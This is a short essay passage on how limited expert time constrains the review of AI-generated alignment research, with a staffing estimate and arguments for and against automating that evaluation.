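Some AI safety work resembles testing without an oracle, such as deciding whether a model is safe in untested conditions, why it behaves as it does, or which research is worth doing. Expert time limits this work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one took days of work by people who knew the question well. If an expert needs two days to grade a paper and each agent produces one every six days, one expert can keep up with three agents. At that rate, 300 agents would need 100 experts, about a sixth of the technical AI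 safety field by the 2025 count.

Employers might not hire those 100 people. They could have an AI reviewer discard the weakest papers first, or read only a sample and accept the risk. And if human judgment on these questions is as unreliable as Bowkis and colleagues believe, more reviewers with the same biases would add little. Better ways of judging would help more, such as breaking hard questions into parts that people can assess more reliably.

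Machines may help develop those methods. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the experimental work on evaluating other AI research. If they succeed, machines will be able to check some work that now requires expert judgment, and experts will have less of it to do. Bowkis and colleagues object that someone has to judge whether a new evaluation method works, and the hardest questions may have no known answers to test it against.
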